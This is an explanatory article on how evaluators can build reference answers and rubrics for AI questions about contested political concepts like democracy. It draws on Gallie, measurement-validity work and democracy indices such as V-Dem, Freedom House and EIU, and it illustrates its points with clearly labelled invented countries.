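# Setting reference answers for AI on contested political concepts

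## Why some political questions have no answer key

A reference answer is the answer, range of answers or grading standard against which an evaluator scores an AI system's outputs. For a sum or a date, the reference answer already exists and the evaluator only has to look it up. But people who know the facts well still disagree about whether a country is a democracy, how free its people are or how corrupt its officials are, partly because they disagree about what the words ought to mean. Philosophers call ideas such as democracy, freedom and corruption contested concepts. For these, the evaluator has to construct a reference answer, usually from a published democracy index or from experts' ratings, and then defend it.

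### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a task and a metric that together stand for something too abstract to observe directly. In the paper's example, GSM8K, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the key, and together they stand for multi-step mathematical reasoning. Of the 445 benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching, alone or with other metrics. Human raters scored answers in 13.0%, and 17.1% used an AI judge, a language model that grades the outputs of other models.

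Google's FACTS Parametric benchmark shows how grading against reference answers works. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, collected 2,104 short factual questions that a model must answer from memory. For a question about the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene, the reference answer is 206 °C, and anything from 203 to 206 °C counts as correct. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares the model's answer with the reference and labels it correct, incorrect, not attempted or unknown. It grades each answer three times, and the evaluators average the grades. Accuracy is the share of correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the fifteen models in the published results, at 76.4%.

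Scoring is easy because Cheng and colleagues admitted only questions with one distinct correct answer that was supported by a Wikipedia page and would not change over time. Three annotators checked each question with its answer and were told to mark the pair "inaccurate" if reliable sources contradicted it or if the topic turned out to be disputed. Pairs that a simple correction could not fix were removed. These rules are sensible for a test of factual recall, but they also exclude nearly every question about whether some country is a democracy.

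Marenia, an invented country, holds a multi-party election every four years, and the same party has won the last five. Candidates must pay a deposit worth three years' average wages. Citizens have almost no say between elections because the national government appoints every mayor. Is Marenia a democracy?

If the evaluator writes "yes" in the key, a model that answers "no, its people govern nothing between elections" loses the point even though it has every fact right. The score then measures whether the model shares the evaluator's definition of democracy rather than what it knows about Marenia. A model that answers "yes if democracy means elections, no if it means self-government" may do no better, because the judge has to choose one of its labels and can give a careful answer the same label as an evasive one. Removing the key and letting the AI judge decide doesn't help, because the judge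 then grades by its own unstated definition.

People ask chatbots contested political questions whether or not evaluators test them, so an evaluator who drops these questions leaves the answers unexamined. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew survey from earlier that year in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they search for information with them. McQue also reports that chatbots were recommending candidates before the midterm elections. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who wanted that kind of help. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, observe that many questions now put to language models, such as how to weigh competing values, have no correct answer to score against. The models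 answer anyway, and often settle on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, worry about this because the same choice reaches many users at once as a finished answer, without the procedures that let people challenge a court's or an agency's reading of a word.

### Gallie's argument

The standard account of why arguments about democracy do not end comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). Gallie starts with two disputes about a picture. People who disagree about whether the painter used oils or tempera know what would settle the question, but people who disagree about whether the picture is a work of art may agree on everything visible in it and still differ over what the term covers. Gallie held that some concepts, including art, social justice and democracy, inevitably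 involve "endless disputes about their proper uses". He considered these disputes genuine because respectable arguments and evidence sustain them, even though no argument can settle them.

Gallie's model case is a made-up sport similar to skittles. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction and another on swerve. The sport has no points, official judges or end of season. "The champions" are whoever plays the game best, and each team's supporters believe that their own side does. They try to persuade the other supporters to back their team and accept their idea of good bowling. Gallie drew seven conditions from the game and then applied them to democracy.

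| Gallie's condition | In the game | In democracy |
|---|---|---|
| The term praises an achievement | "The champions" play best | To call a decision democratic is usually to approve of it |
| The achievement has several parts | Speed, direction, height, swerve, spin | Power to choose and remove governments; equal access to office; active participation at all levels |
| People can rank the parts differently | Some supporters put speed first, others direction | Any of the three can come first |
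| The standard is open to change that nobody can predict | A new ground or a different light alters what counts as great bowling | Targets rise and fall with what is politically possible |
| Users know that others contest their use | Supporters argue for their team against rival teams | Each side defends its own use and attacks the others |
| All users accept the authority of a common exemplar | An earlier team whose play everyone admires | A long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality |
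| Rivalry plausibly sustains or improves on the exemplar | Speed bowlers improve because they must woo the admirers of direction | Gallie left this open: rivalry may only inflame conflict |

The first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. The last two are meant to justify its continued use. Gallie admitted that none of his real examples fits all seven exactly.

Gallie treats the power to vote a government out as only one part of democracy among several, which someone might rank below the others. This is the most disputable step in his paper, and many readers will resist it. He argued that a society without Western-style elections could still give its citizens equal access to office and a constant share in public life, and have a government responsive to opinion. He thought Westerners insisted on elections because they mistook a truth about how democracy had taken root in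 the West for a universal one. Someone who thinks that a government nobody can remove is no democracy at all will remain unpersuaded, though Gallie could reply that this person has joined the dispute without refuting his account of it.

A deeper objection is that there may be no dispute. Suppose two people argue about whether footballers may carry the ball, until they realize that one means soccer and the other American football. They then have nothing left to argue about. In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers treats the possibility of ending a disagreement this way as a central mark of a merely verbal dispute. Perhaps "democracy" works the same way, and those who prize elections and those who prize participation need only two words instead of one. Gallie raised this objection against himself, asking whether his teams might simply have different aims, one fast bowling and another straight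 bowling, and only imagine that they compete.

His reply is that all the teams learned by imitating and adapting a common exemplar, an earlier style of play that they all still regard as the way to play. Each team claims to be its true successor, so giving each team's style a separate name would not address their dispute. Similarly, if one side's version of democracy were called "electoral democracy" and the other's "participatory democracy", many on both sides would keep arguing, because each side believes that its version is what the revolts and reforms were for.

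Ernest Gellner complained that Gallie's exemplar smuggled in an uncontested concept behind the contested one. Michael Freeden similarly argued that if everyone accepts the authority of the original, there is a correct version from which the others depart. Democracy's exemplar has the opposite weakness, because it is a loose family of movements that may be too vague to connect the rival uses. John Gray and Barry Clarke worried instead that if no use can be shown to be best, any eccentric use is as good as any other. Gallie's answer was that an argument can have force even for people it fails to convert. For example, a fine display of speed bowling may win over a wavering supporter and only trouble another team's loyal supporters, but all of them can see why it counts.

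An evaluator can draw on this exchange without deciding whether the exemplar works. Several readings of "democracy" are defensible, but not every reading is. If one family fills every office in a country, nobody votes and the police break up public meetings, the country meets none of Gallie's three descriptions, and "no" is a safe reference answer to whether it is a democracy. Reference answers are harder to set for countries like Marenia, which meet some of the descriptions but not others.

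### Four disagreements about Marenia

Ana calls Marenia a democracy and Tomas denies it. At least four different things could lie behind that, and they call for different remedies.

People may disagree about a political question because they lack facts. Ana believes that officials counted the last vote honestly, while Tomas suspects that they stuffed ballot boxes in the rural districts. More evidence could settle their disagreement, at least if the tallies from individual polling stations survive.

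The wording may also be vague. Ana and Tomas agree that a democracy needs elections the government could lose, but that doesn't settle how real the chance must be. The opposition once came within four points and has otherwise trailed by twenty. Gur-Arieh and colleagues illustrate vagueness with "tall", which picks out a single property but has no exact height at which it begins to apply. Ana and Tomas could know every poll and election result and still draw the line in different places, so someone has to stipulate a cut-off.

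They may also be using different definitions. Ana means that voters can remove the government, and Tomas means that citizens take part in running things all year round. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call a term with several distinct meanings ambiguous, and note that it can also be vague. More facts about Marenia wouldn't settle this disagreement either, but it would help if each said what they meant. Ana could then grant that Marenians have little say between elections, and Tomas could grant that they can vote the government out. If both then lose interest in the argument, it arose only because they used the word differently, as in the football example.

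If they keep arguing, they probably disagree about values. Tomas thinks that people who cannot choose their own mayor do not meaningfully rule themselves. Ana thinks that the power to dismiss rulers matters more than anything else on the list. No study of Marenia will show which of them has ranked the goods correctly. Evidence can still matter indirectly. If Ana puts elections first because she believes they prevent abuses of power, a good comparison of abuses across countries might change her mind, but it won't if she would put elections first whatever the consequences.

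Evidence can remove the factual disagreement but can only sometimes nudge the one about values. In practice, the four kinds of disagreement are mixed together. If one rater gives Marenia a 3 out of 10 and another gives it a 7, an evaluator cannot tell from the scores which kind produced the gap.

### When the raters agree

Raters can also agree on a wrong score. Three raters score press freedom in Marenia from 0 to 10, all relying on the same briefing written by the information ministry. All three give an 8, and a month later they give an 8 again. The briefing omits that the ministry closed four newspapers that year, which would lower the score to 3 under the raters' own scoring guide. Their scores have perfect reliability (how far repeated or independent measurements agree) but poor validity (how far a measurement captures the concept the evaluator wants to measure).

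AI raters make this mistake on a large scale. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a test of nine AI judges on items that had correct labels. All nine were wrong on 51 items, 5.1% of the set, when fewer than one such item would have been expected if their errors were independent. The nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how an AI judge that shares another model's mistake marks the wrong answer as correct, and so overrates models weaker than itself. In both studies, the researchers could catch the errors because they had an answer key.

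Two panels of human raters can each be reliable and still barely agree with each other. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reexamined 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated on qualities such as coherence and relevance. Each panel's average was reliable, at 0.71 to 0.96 for the experts and about 0.82 to 0.83 for the crowdworkers, where 1 is perfect. But the correlation between the two panels was only 0.006 to 0.072. The experts' scores depended noticeably on which system had written the summary, while the crowdworkers' scores varied with the news article instead. The same AI judge looked good against one panel (correlations of 0.43 to 0.61) and useless against the other (0.03 to 0.07).

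Both panels had the same written instructions, though the experts had a second round in which they could see one another's first scores. Narayanan claims only that one panel cannot replace the other, not that either was right. An evaluator who mainly wants to rank summarization systems has a reason to prefer the experts, because their scores at least differ between systems. It would be harder to choose between two panels that disagreed about Marenia, because preferring one panel may already mean preferring its idea of democracy.

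## Restating the question so that it can be graded

An evaluator can rewrite the question to choose a meaning of "democracy" openly before rating begins, rather than let the choice of panel determine it. Several questions close to "Is Marenia a democracy?" have agreed answers. Each tests something slightly different from the original, so the evaluator also needs to know what the new question no longer tests.

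### Four levels between a word and a score

Political scientists have worked on the same problem when measuring concepts such as democracy. *Measurement Validity* (2001), by Robert Adcock and David Collier, separates four levels, from concept to measurement. The background concept is all the meanings that people attach to a word such as "democracy". The systematized concept is the definition that a researcher chooses and spells out. Indicators are questions that connect this definition to things people can observe, such as whether more than one party stood for election. Scores are what particular countries receive when someone answers those questions.

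In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluating generative AI is the same kind of work, because concepts such as reasoning and stereotyping are as abstract as democracy and often as disputed. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. Their one change to the scheme is to make the indicators part of the definition and use the third level for the instruments that produce scores, such as instructions for annotators.

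| Level | Marenia | Demeaning text in a chatbot's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by "democracy" | Everything people mean by demeaning a group |
| Chosen definition | Voters can remove the government in a fair election | Text that likens women, people over 40 or people with disabilities to animals, objects or diseases |
| Indicators and how to score them | Did rival parties stand? Did officials count honestly? Experts answer from 0 to 4 | How often does each comparison occur? Annotators count |
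| Scores | 4 and 2 | 2 animal comparisons + 1 disease comparison = 3 |

The levels help because they separate two complaints that sound alike. Suppose Marenia gets 7 out of 10 for democracy and Tomas calls that absurd. He may mean that officials rigged the count, so 7 is too high even if democracy is only about removing governments. Or he may accept the count but think democracy is about something else. Adcock and Collier use the example of Mexico before 2000, when its long-dominant party lost the presidency. Someone who doubts that Mexico deserved 5 out of 10 has to say whether the scorer misapplied the definition or the definition is a poor one. Only the first is a problem of validity in their sense, and the second is a separate argument that new scores will not settle.

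Researchers may still need to revise a definition after seeing the scores it produces. Some Central and South American countries scored well on measures of democracy because they held fairly free elections, although their armies kept whole areas of policy out of the elected government's control. Several scholars responded by adding the condition that the elected government must actually be able to govern. Evaluators should try their definition on a few awkward countries before they test any model, because it is much harder to defend if they change it after seeing which models did well.

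### How AI evaluations skip a level

Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, give only a broad definition of a stereotype and leave the rest to crowdworkers. One crowdworker may think a true generalization about a group can be a stereotype while another thinks it can't, and the score mixes the two views.

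Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed offered a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions were of concepts with many possible meanings or no clear one. They advise stating one meaning anyway and, where there is no agreement, also stating what the concept excludes. A definition of reasoning, for instance, could exclude repeating memorized answers.

Social scientists who use language models have not done better. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examines 50 tasks from eight leading journals in which researchers prompted a model to measure a social concept. In 29 of them, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. Only four prompts had a detailed definition with rules about what to include and exclude. Another prompt asked whether a post was offensive, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and left the model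 to decide what "offensive" meant.

Competing definitions of a task can change the final ranking of models. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) studied tests of whether a system can tell that two expressions, such as "Robert" and "he", refer to the same person. The tests use competing definitions of this task and rank models differently, even though the task looks far less contentious than defining democracy.

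### Asking for a fact

The evaluator can replace "Is Marenia a democracy?" with "Did more than one party stand in Marenia's last national election?" The correct answer is in the official record, and Ana and Tomas can both accept it, whatever they think democracy is.

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that publishes expert-coded indices, makes a similar distinction in its own data. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) separates factual indicators, which research assistants fill in from existing sources, from those that need the judgement of country experts. It notes that a secretive regime may hide the value of its economic output but cannot hide the existence of an election.

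The evaluator no longer learns whether the model can tell a real election from a sham. At the end of 2025, V-Dem counted 31 liberal democracies, 56 electoral democracies, 57 electoral autocracies and 35 closed autocracies, according to Democracy Without Borders. Electoral autocracies hold multi-party elections on paper but fall short of democratic standards. A model that said "yes, it holds multi-party elections" about every country would therefore be right about 144 of the 179, or 80%, without knowing anything about them. Better factual questions cover details that vary between countries, such as who appoints Marenia's mayors or how large a deposit its candidates pay. Even a perfect score on those shows only that the model knows the country, since none of them requires it to draw a conclusion.

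### Asking how an index classifies a country

An attributed question asks what a named source reported. For example, the correct answer to "How did V-Dem classify the United States for 2025?" is "as an electoral democracy". According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the country lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years.

The question has to be worded exactly. The V-Dem Institute's *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset* gives the United States 0.57 out of 1 on the Liberal Democracy Index for 2025 and 0.74 on the Electoral Democracy Index. For 2024 the figures were 0.75 and 0.84. "What is America's V-Dem score?" therefore has at least four defensible answers, and an evaluator with only one of them in the key would mark the other three wrong. The question should name the index and the year, and also the dataset version,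 because V-Dem occasionally adjusts its methods.

V-Dem also publishes a credible interval, the range in which its statistical model places the true value with a stated probability. For the 0.57, the 68% interval runs from 0.51 to 0.62. An evaluator should not accept every answer in that range, because the interval measures uncertainty about the United States, not about which figure V-Dem published. A model that gives V-Dem's best estimate as 0.61 is wrong. The evaluator may allow some tolerance for rounding, but should not base its size on the interval.

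Attributed questions reveal little about a model's judgement. A model can repeat "electoral democracy" without being able to name anything that changed in 2025. Another might reason well about that year's events, but if its training data ended before the 2026 release, it will probably answer "liberal democracy" and be marked wrong. That result is misleading unless the evaluator wants to know whether the model is up to date on published ratings.

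### Asking under a stated definition

The evaluator can also put the definition in the question: "Does Marenia meet the conditions for democracy in Robert Dahl's *On Democracy*?" Dahl (2015), in *On Democracy*, lists six institutions that a democratic country needs at a minimum:

- elected officials who control government policy
- free, fair and frequent elections
- freedom of expression
- independent sources of information, with legal protection
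- freedom to form associations, including parties
- inclusive citizenship, which gives every permanent adult resident these rights, including the right to stand for office

Dahl looked at what reformers had historically demanded, the countries people commonly call democracies, and what a hypothetical country would need, and found that all three led to the same list of institutions. This book lists six, but Coppedge and colleagues refer to Dahl's seven, so it matters which title is cited.

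Marenia's voters elect the officials who run national policy, so it has the first institution even though nobody elects the mayors. It has the second if the count was honest. The closure of four newspapers counts against it on independent information, but how heavily depends on what other sources remain. On inclusive citizenship, the law lets anyone stand for office, but few people can afford the deposit of three years' wages. A correct answer assesses all six institutions, cites evidence for each, and reaches a verdict that follows from those assessments.

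Two careful raters could still disagree about the deposit. Dahl's list removes the ambiguity in "democracy" but leaves a good deal of vagueness. He requires elections in which coercion is "comparatively uncommon" and associations that are "relatively independent", without saying how uncommon or how independent.

Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg (2018), in *Regimes of the World (RoW)*, remove the vagueness by setting cut-offs. Their scheme, which V-Dem uses for its classifications, counts a country as a democracy if it passes three tests on V-Dem's data:

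- more than 2, on a scale from 0 to 4, for multi-party elections
- more than 2, on a scale from 0 to 4, for free and fair elections
- more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the Electoral Democracy Index, which measures Dahl's institutions

If Marenia scored 3.0, 2.4 and 0.53, it would be a democracy. If the last score were 0.49, it would be an electoral autocracy, though hardly anyone living there would notice the difference. Lührmann and colleagues acknowledge that any such line is arbitrary, and they use V-Dem's uncertainty estimates to flag countries close to it. An evaluator can use the same method to leave those countries out of a yes-or-no test.

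A rival definition may reverse the answer. Lührmann and colleagues describe one that requires power to have already changed hands under the current electoral rules. Marenia fails that test if it adopted its rules just before the ruling party's first victory, even if its elections are honest. They object that governments in real democracies sometimes keep winning because they have the advantages of office. Definitions also differ on suffrage. Another that they review requires only that most men can vote. Switzerland in 1960, where women could not vote in national elections, meets that requirement but fails Dahl's condition of inclusive citizenship.

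Overall, the scheme disagreed with existing datasets on 7% to 12% of country-years (one country in one year). In a similar batch of 200 questions, switching definitions would change 14 to 24 reference answers, which could easily reverse the ranking of two models whose scores are a few points apart.

An evaluator who supplies the definition cannot see which one the model would have chosen, or whether it would have identified the need for one. Desai and colleagues cite work by Halterman and Keith in which detailed definitions in the prompt sometimes made models perform worse. A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may have misjudged Marenia, or it may have ignored the definition and answered from its usual idea of democracy. Asking for a separate verdict on each condition makes it easier to tell which happened.

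### Leaving the question open

Chatbot users mostly ask the open question, "Is Marenia democratic?", which has no single correct verdict. A good answer gets the facts right, makes clear which meaning of "democratic" it uses, and mentions another reasonable meaning that would change the conclusion. The evaluator grades the answer with a rubric, a written list of criteria.

Coppedge and colleagues find seven principles in the literature on democracy, which can serve as a starting list of reasonable meanings: electoral, liberal, majoritarian, consensual, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian. Marenia does tolerably on the electoral principle and badly on the participatory one, and an answer that explains this deserves credit whatever it concludes. Dahl points out that people use "democracy" both for an ideal and for actual governments that only partly achieve it. An answer that no country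 is truly democratic may be right about the ideal, but the user learns nothing about Marenia from it.

An open question doesn't give the evaluator a clean measure of accuracy. Two models can both get 6 out of 10, one for inventing an election result and the other for not defining democracy. Also asking a few factual questions helps to separate these failures. An open question needs a date too, because raters can disagree even about which regime it refers to.

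### Does the definition decide the dispute?

A critic will say that rewriting the questions avoids the hard part. Attributed questions have answers, but they test whether a model has memorized an index. Questions with a definition attached have answers because the evaluator has already taken a side. If the definition requires only that the government can be removed, the evaluator has adopted Ana's view and will mark Tomas's wrong.

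The part about attributed questions is correct. They test recall rather than judgement, however carefully they are worded. The part about definitions is largely correct. Coppedge and colleagues write that they would not call a regime without elections democratic "in any sense", but Gallie thought a society without Western-style elections might qualify. An evaluator who uses V-Dem's classifications as the reference has ruled against Gallie, probably without considering the disagreement.

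Frederic Schaffer, who studies how ordinary people use political words, makes a related criticism. He accuses Adcock, Collier and others of "one-sidedness" because they keep the meanings that matter to the researcher and ignore those that matter to the people under study. Marenians might mainly use "democracy" to mean having a say in their own town. A definition built on national elections would then miss what they care about. Adcock, looking back on his work with Collier, answers that Schaffer does the same thing to the scholars he criticizes by lumping together people who see their own work quite differently. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Schaffer's criticism.

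Adcock's positive case is stronger. He argues that researchers should justify definitions by their purpose instead of defending them as right or wrong, and accept that others with different aims will sensibly choose differently. An evaluator has a good reason to define democracy by elections if the chatbot advises election monitors, but not if its users are planning local government reform. The background concept still rules out eccentric definitions, such as defining democracy as low inflation.

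If the evaluator states the choice, other people can examine it, contest it and propose a replacement. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) presents this as the main advantage of an explicit definition. Wallach and colleagues add that far more people can take part. Someone from Marenia who could never audit the code behind an AI judge can read "voters can remove the government" and object that it leaves out the mayors. Coppedge and colleagues want "to provide guidance, not to legislate", and expect others to take the V-Dem indicators apart and rebuild them like Lego.

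If Tomas refused to choose a definition, the raters or the model would choose one for him where he couldn't see it. More people will see "Model A is 85% accurate on democracy" than will read the paragraph defining the word, so the definition should go into the name of the score, as in "85% agreement with V-Dem's 2025 regime types". *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting AI judges, would have evaluators record the definition, the criteria they derived from it and what those criteria leave out.

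Writing a good definition also takes work, and AI help has been unreliable so far. Agarwal and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model draft definitions of hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, and one expert per concept spent about 15 hours assessing the results. For digital empathy, a draft from a single prompt got 4 out of 5 for clarity, while one from a more elaborate process with several AI agents got 1. For hate-based rhetoric, both AI drafts got 1, and so did a version the researchers adapted from a published paper. These scores are only suggestive because each concept had one expert, but they give no reason to skip human review.

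### Sorting a batch of questions

An evaluator with a few hundred questions can take each one through these steps:

1. Add the country and the date, and name the government if power changed hands that year.
2. Write down what a good score should show: that the model knows events, knows published ratings, can apply a standard or can handle a disputed word.
3. If the aim is knowledge of events, and people with rival definitions would accept the same record as settling the matter, ask a factual question.
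4. If the aim is knowledge of a published rating, ask an attributed question that names the index, version and year.
5. If the aim is to see whether the model can apply a standard, put a definition with cut-offs in the question. Work out the answer under one rival definition as well, and note whether it changes.
6. If the answer turns on how to rank competing goods, or the aim is to see how the model handles the dispute, leave the question open and write a rubric.

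For example, an evaluator might include "Is the United States still a liberal democracy?" in a batch that checks whether models keep up with published ratings. The evaluator would then stop at step 4 and restate the question as "Which regime type did V-Dem assign to the United States for 2025, in version 16 of its data?" The reference answer is "electoral democracy". If the evaluator wanted to know whether a model can recognize democratic decline for itself, they would continue to step 5.

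The question "Is Marenia's roads minister corrupt?" needs a definition of corruption before it can be graded. Records show that in 2025 the minister gave a contract to her brother's firm, which Marenian law allows. The answer is yes if corruption means using public office for private gain and a relative's gain counts, but no if corruption requires breaking the law. The evaluator should therefore either justify one definition for the purpose at hand or ask the question twice, once under each definition.

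The question "Are Marenians freer in 2025 than they were in 2020?" goes all the way to step 6. Suppose the government abolished exit permits for foreign travel in 2023 and closed the four newspapers in 2025. Whether each event happened is a good factual question. Whether the right to leave outweighs the loss of the newspapers depends on how someone ranks the two freedoms. The rubric should therefore give credit for reporting both changes and explaining the weight placed on each, but not for which verdict the answer reaches.

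## Choosing a democracy index as the reference

An evaluator who puts a definition in the question, or asks what a named source reported, still has to choose the source. Several organizations have rated most of the world's countries for many years. Their verdicts on the United States in 2025 range from "free" to "no longer considered a democracy", so a model's answer could be right or wrong depending on which organization the evaluator picked. Much of the difference comes from what each organization counts as democracy and how it combines the parts into a rating.

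### What each organization rates

V-Dem publishes five democracy indices. The Electoral Democracy Index measures Dahl's institutions, and each of the other four combines it with one further principle: liberal, participatory, deliberative or egalitarian. The Liberal Democracy Index adds individual liberties, equality before the law, and the power of courts and legislature to restrain the executive. Coppedge and colleagues could not find a defensible way to measure the majoritarian and consensual principles in full. Usually at least five country experts answer each question that requires judgement, and a statistical model combines their answers. V-Dem releases individual experts' scores without their names, along with the indicators, indices and credible intervals.

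Freedom House, an American non-profit organization, rates freedom, which is broader than democracy. Freedom House (2026) scores each country from 0 to 4 on ten questions about political rights and fifteen about civil liberties, for a maximum of 100. Some of these questions would be out of place in a test of democracy, such as whether people can own property, choose whom to marry and live free from insurgent violence. Freedom House includes them because it wants to know how free individuals are, whoever restricts them. For the 2026 edition, 134 analysts drafted the scores and defended them at review meetings with staff and 28 advisers, who worked towards a consensus. They started from the previous year's scores and typically changed one only if something had happened to justify it. The totals determine whether a country is rated Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

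The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research business within The Economist Group, averages each country's scores in five categories: electoral process and pluralism, functioning of government, political participation, political culture, and civil liberties. The scores are based on 60 questions, described in *Varieties of Measurement* (Møller and Skaaning, 2021). One EIU country expert answers 42 of them, and the other answers come from opinion surveys (14) and public statistics (four). EIU staff then adjust the results to keep countries comparable. EIU publishes neither the answers nor the experts' names, so outsiders cannot trace why a country received its score.

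Møller and Skaaning also object that EIU mixes democracy with its possible causes. Citizens' trust in their institutions may help a democracy survive without being part of what makes a country democratic. In EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), Denmark rose from seventh place to third because public confidence in the government increased, partly after a stand-off with the United States over Greenland. Canada gained 0.4 points, helped by better perceptions of corruption and greater confidence in its government. But Canada's score on V-Dem's liberal index did not change, according to the figures in Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy*. The two organizations also rank Canada and France in opposite order. EIU gave Canada 9.08 and France just above 8, while V-Dem gave Canada 0.74 and France 0.80.

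Polity, a dataset from the Center for Systemic Peace in Virginia, describes patterns of authority: how a country chooses its executive, what limits the executive's power and how openly political groups compete. The scale runs from −10 to +10, and +6 is the threshold for democracy. Polity is hard to use for recent years because the downloadable data stop at 2018. The American government stopped funding the project in 2020, after a consultant to the task force that paid for it had written an algorithm to produce the scores automatically. The center is withholding new human scores until it finds other funding, because they could be used to check the algorithm's output.

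International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, rates 174 countries separately on representation, rights, rule of law and participation, with 17 narrower ratings beneath these four. It refuses to combine them into an overall score. *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026), which sets out the ratings, argues that democracy rests on popular control and political equality, and that countries can achieve both through different institutions and to different degrees. A single "mash-up" index would hide these differences.

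That is inconvenient for an evaluator who wants one number, but it can avoid a dispute. Tomas's complaint about Marenia is that the government appoints the mayors. International IDEA rates local democracy separately, so an evaluator can test what a model knows about local democracy without deciding how much mayors should count towards democracy as a whole. However, International IDEA builds its ratings from 155 indicators in other people's datasets, so its agreement with one of those datasets is not independent confirmation.

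### How V-Dem turns answers into a score

V-Dem labels its factual indicators type A (for example, what share of adults may legally vote) and its expert judgements type C (for example, how hard the government tries to censor the media). Where V-Dem measures both what the law promises and what happens in practice, its indices rely mainly on the measure of practice. The final score therefore depends heavily on judgement, most of which the evaluator cannot check against an official record.

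The Electoral Democracy Index has five components, each scored from 0 to 1. V-Dem combines them in two ways and takes the average:

Weighted sum = ⅛ elected officials + ¼ clean elections + ¼ freedom of association + ⅛ suffrage + ¼ freedom of expression

Product = elected officials × clean elections × freedom of association × suffrage × freedom of expression

Electoral Democracy Index = ½ weighted sum + ½ product

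Elected officials and suffrage get half the weight of the other components in the sum because a country can score well on them by meeting formal requirements. A dictatorship can let every adult vote and still count the ballots dishonestly.

Suppose there are two countries, Corland and Pellia. Corland scores 0.8 on every component. Pellia scores a perfect 1 on four components but only 0.2 on freedom of expression, because its government controls nearly all the media.

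| | Corland | Pellia |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.80 | ¾ + (¼ × 0.2) = 0.80 |
| Product | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33 | 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 |
| Index | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The weighted sum puts the two countries level because Pellia's strengths make up for its censorship, but the product puts Pellia well behind because one low component pulls down the whole score.

Political scientists disagree about which is right. Coppedge and colleagues trace the product to Giovanni Sartori, who held that every defining feature of a concept is necessary. On this view, letting all adults vote hardly matters if the opposition cannot stand for election. A Pellian might say the same about an honest count when voters heard from only one side.

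The argument for letting strengths compensate for weaknesses is that some undemocratic countries are much worse than others. Swiss women could not vote in national elections before 1971, but they could join associations, strike, protest and read an independent press, which Italians under Mussolini could not. Liechtenstein before 2003 is a harder case for multiplying the components, because its executive was not elected. If the elected-officials component is zero, the product is zero, so a free society with an unelected executive gets the same score as a police state. Coppedge and colleagues find both arguments sound and have "no strong reason" to prefer either, so they give each approach half the weight.

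They also report that their index correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with versions that use only the sum, only the product or other weights. An evaluator who asks a model to rank countries from around the world can therefore mostly ignore the formula. The formula does matter for a yes-or-no question, because the formulas produce different average scores. The classification scheme V-Dem uses counts a country as a democracy only if it scores above 0.5 on this index. Corland passes and Pellia, at exactly 0.50, fails, but both would pass if the index used only the sum, and both would fail if it used only the product.

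EIU uses simple averages with few adjustments, so strengths in one category can largely make up for weaknesses in another. Møller and Skaaning point out that for 2019 it rated Singapore a flawed democracy (6.02) and Guinea-Bissau authoritarian (2.63), although Guinea-Bissau's recent elections had arguably been more competitive. They call this implausible because they consider free elections indispensable to democracy. Skaaning helped to build V-Dem, a rival to EIU's index, but readers can judge the example without trusting him. Those who think that competent government can partly replace competitive elections will accept Singapore's higher score, but others should avoid EIU as a reference.

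Freedom House also adds up points, but its separate label, "electoral democracy", has minimum requirements that high scores elsewhere cannot offset. For that label, a country needs at least 7 of the 12 points for its electoral process, 20 of the 40 for political rights and 30 of the 60 for civil liberties.

For the Liberal Democracy Index, V-Dem combines the electoral index (E) with a score for liberal protections (L):

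Liberal Democracy Index = ¼ E^1.585 + ¼ L + ½ (E^1.585 × L)

V-Dem chose the exponent 1.585 so that a country with perfect liberal protections and an electoral score of 0.5 would score 0.5 overall. Good courts can raise a country's score only so far if its electoral democracy is weak.

### The United States in 2025

The ratings of the United States show how much the results of these methods can differ for the same country in the same year.

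| Source | Score | Verdict | Date or period |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, liberal index | 0.57 out of 1 (68% interval 0.51 to 0.62) | Electoral democracy, no longer a liberal one | 31 December 2025 |
| V-Dem, electoral index | 0.74 out of 1 (68% interval 0.69 to 0.79) | The same | 31 December 2025 |
| Freedom House | 81 out of 100 | Free | Calendar year 2025 |
| EIU | 7.65 out of 10 | Flawed democracy | Calendar year 2025 |
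| Polity | 0, from −10 to +10 | No longer a democracy | 20 January 2025 |

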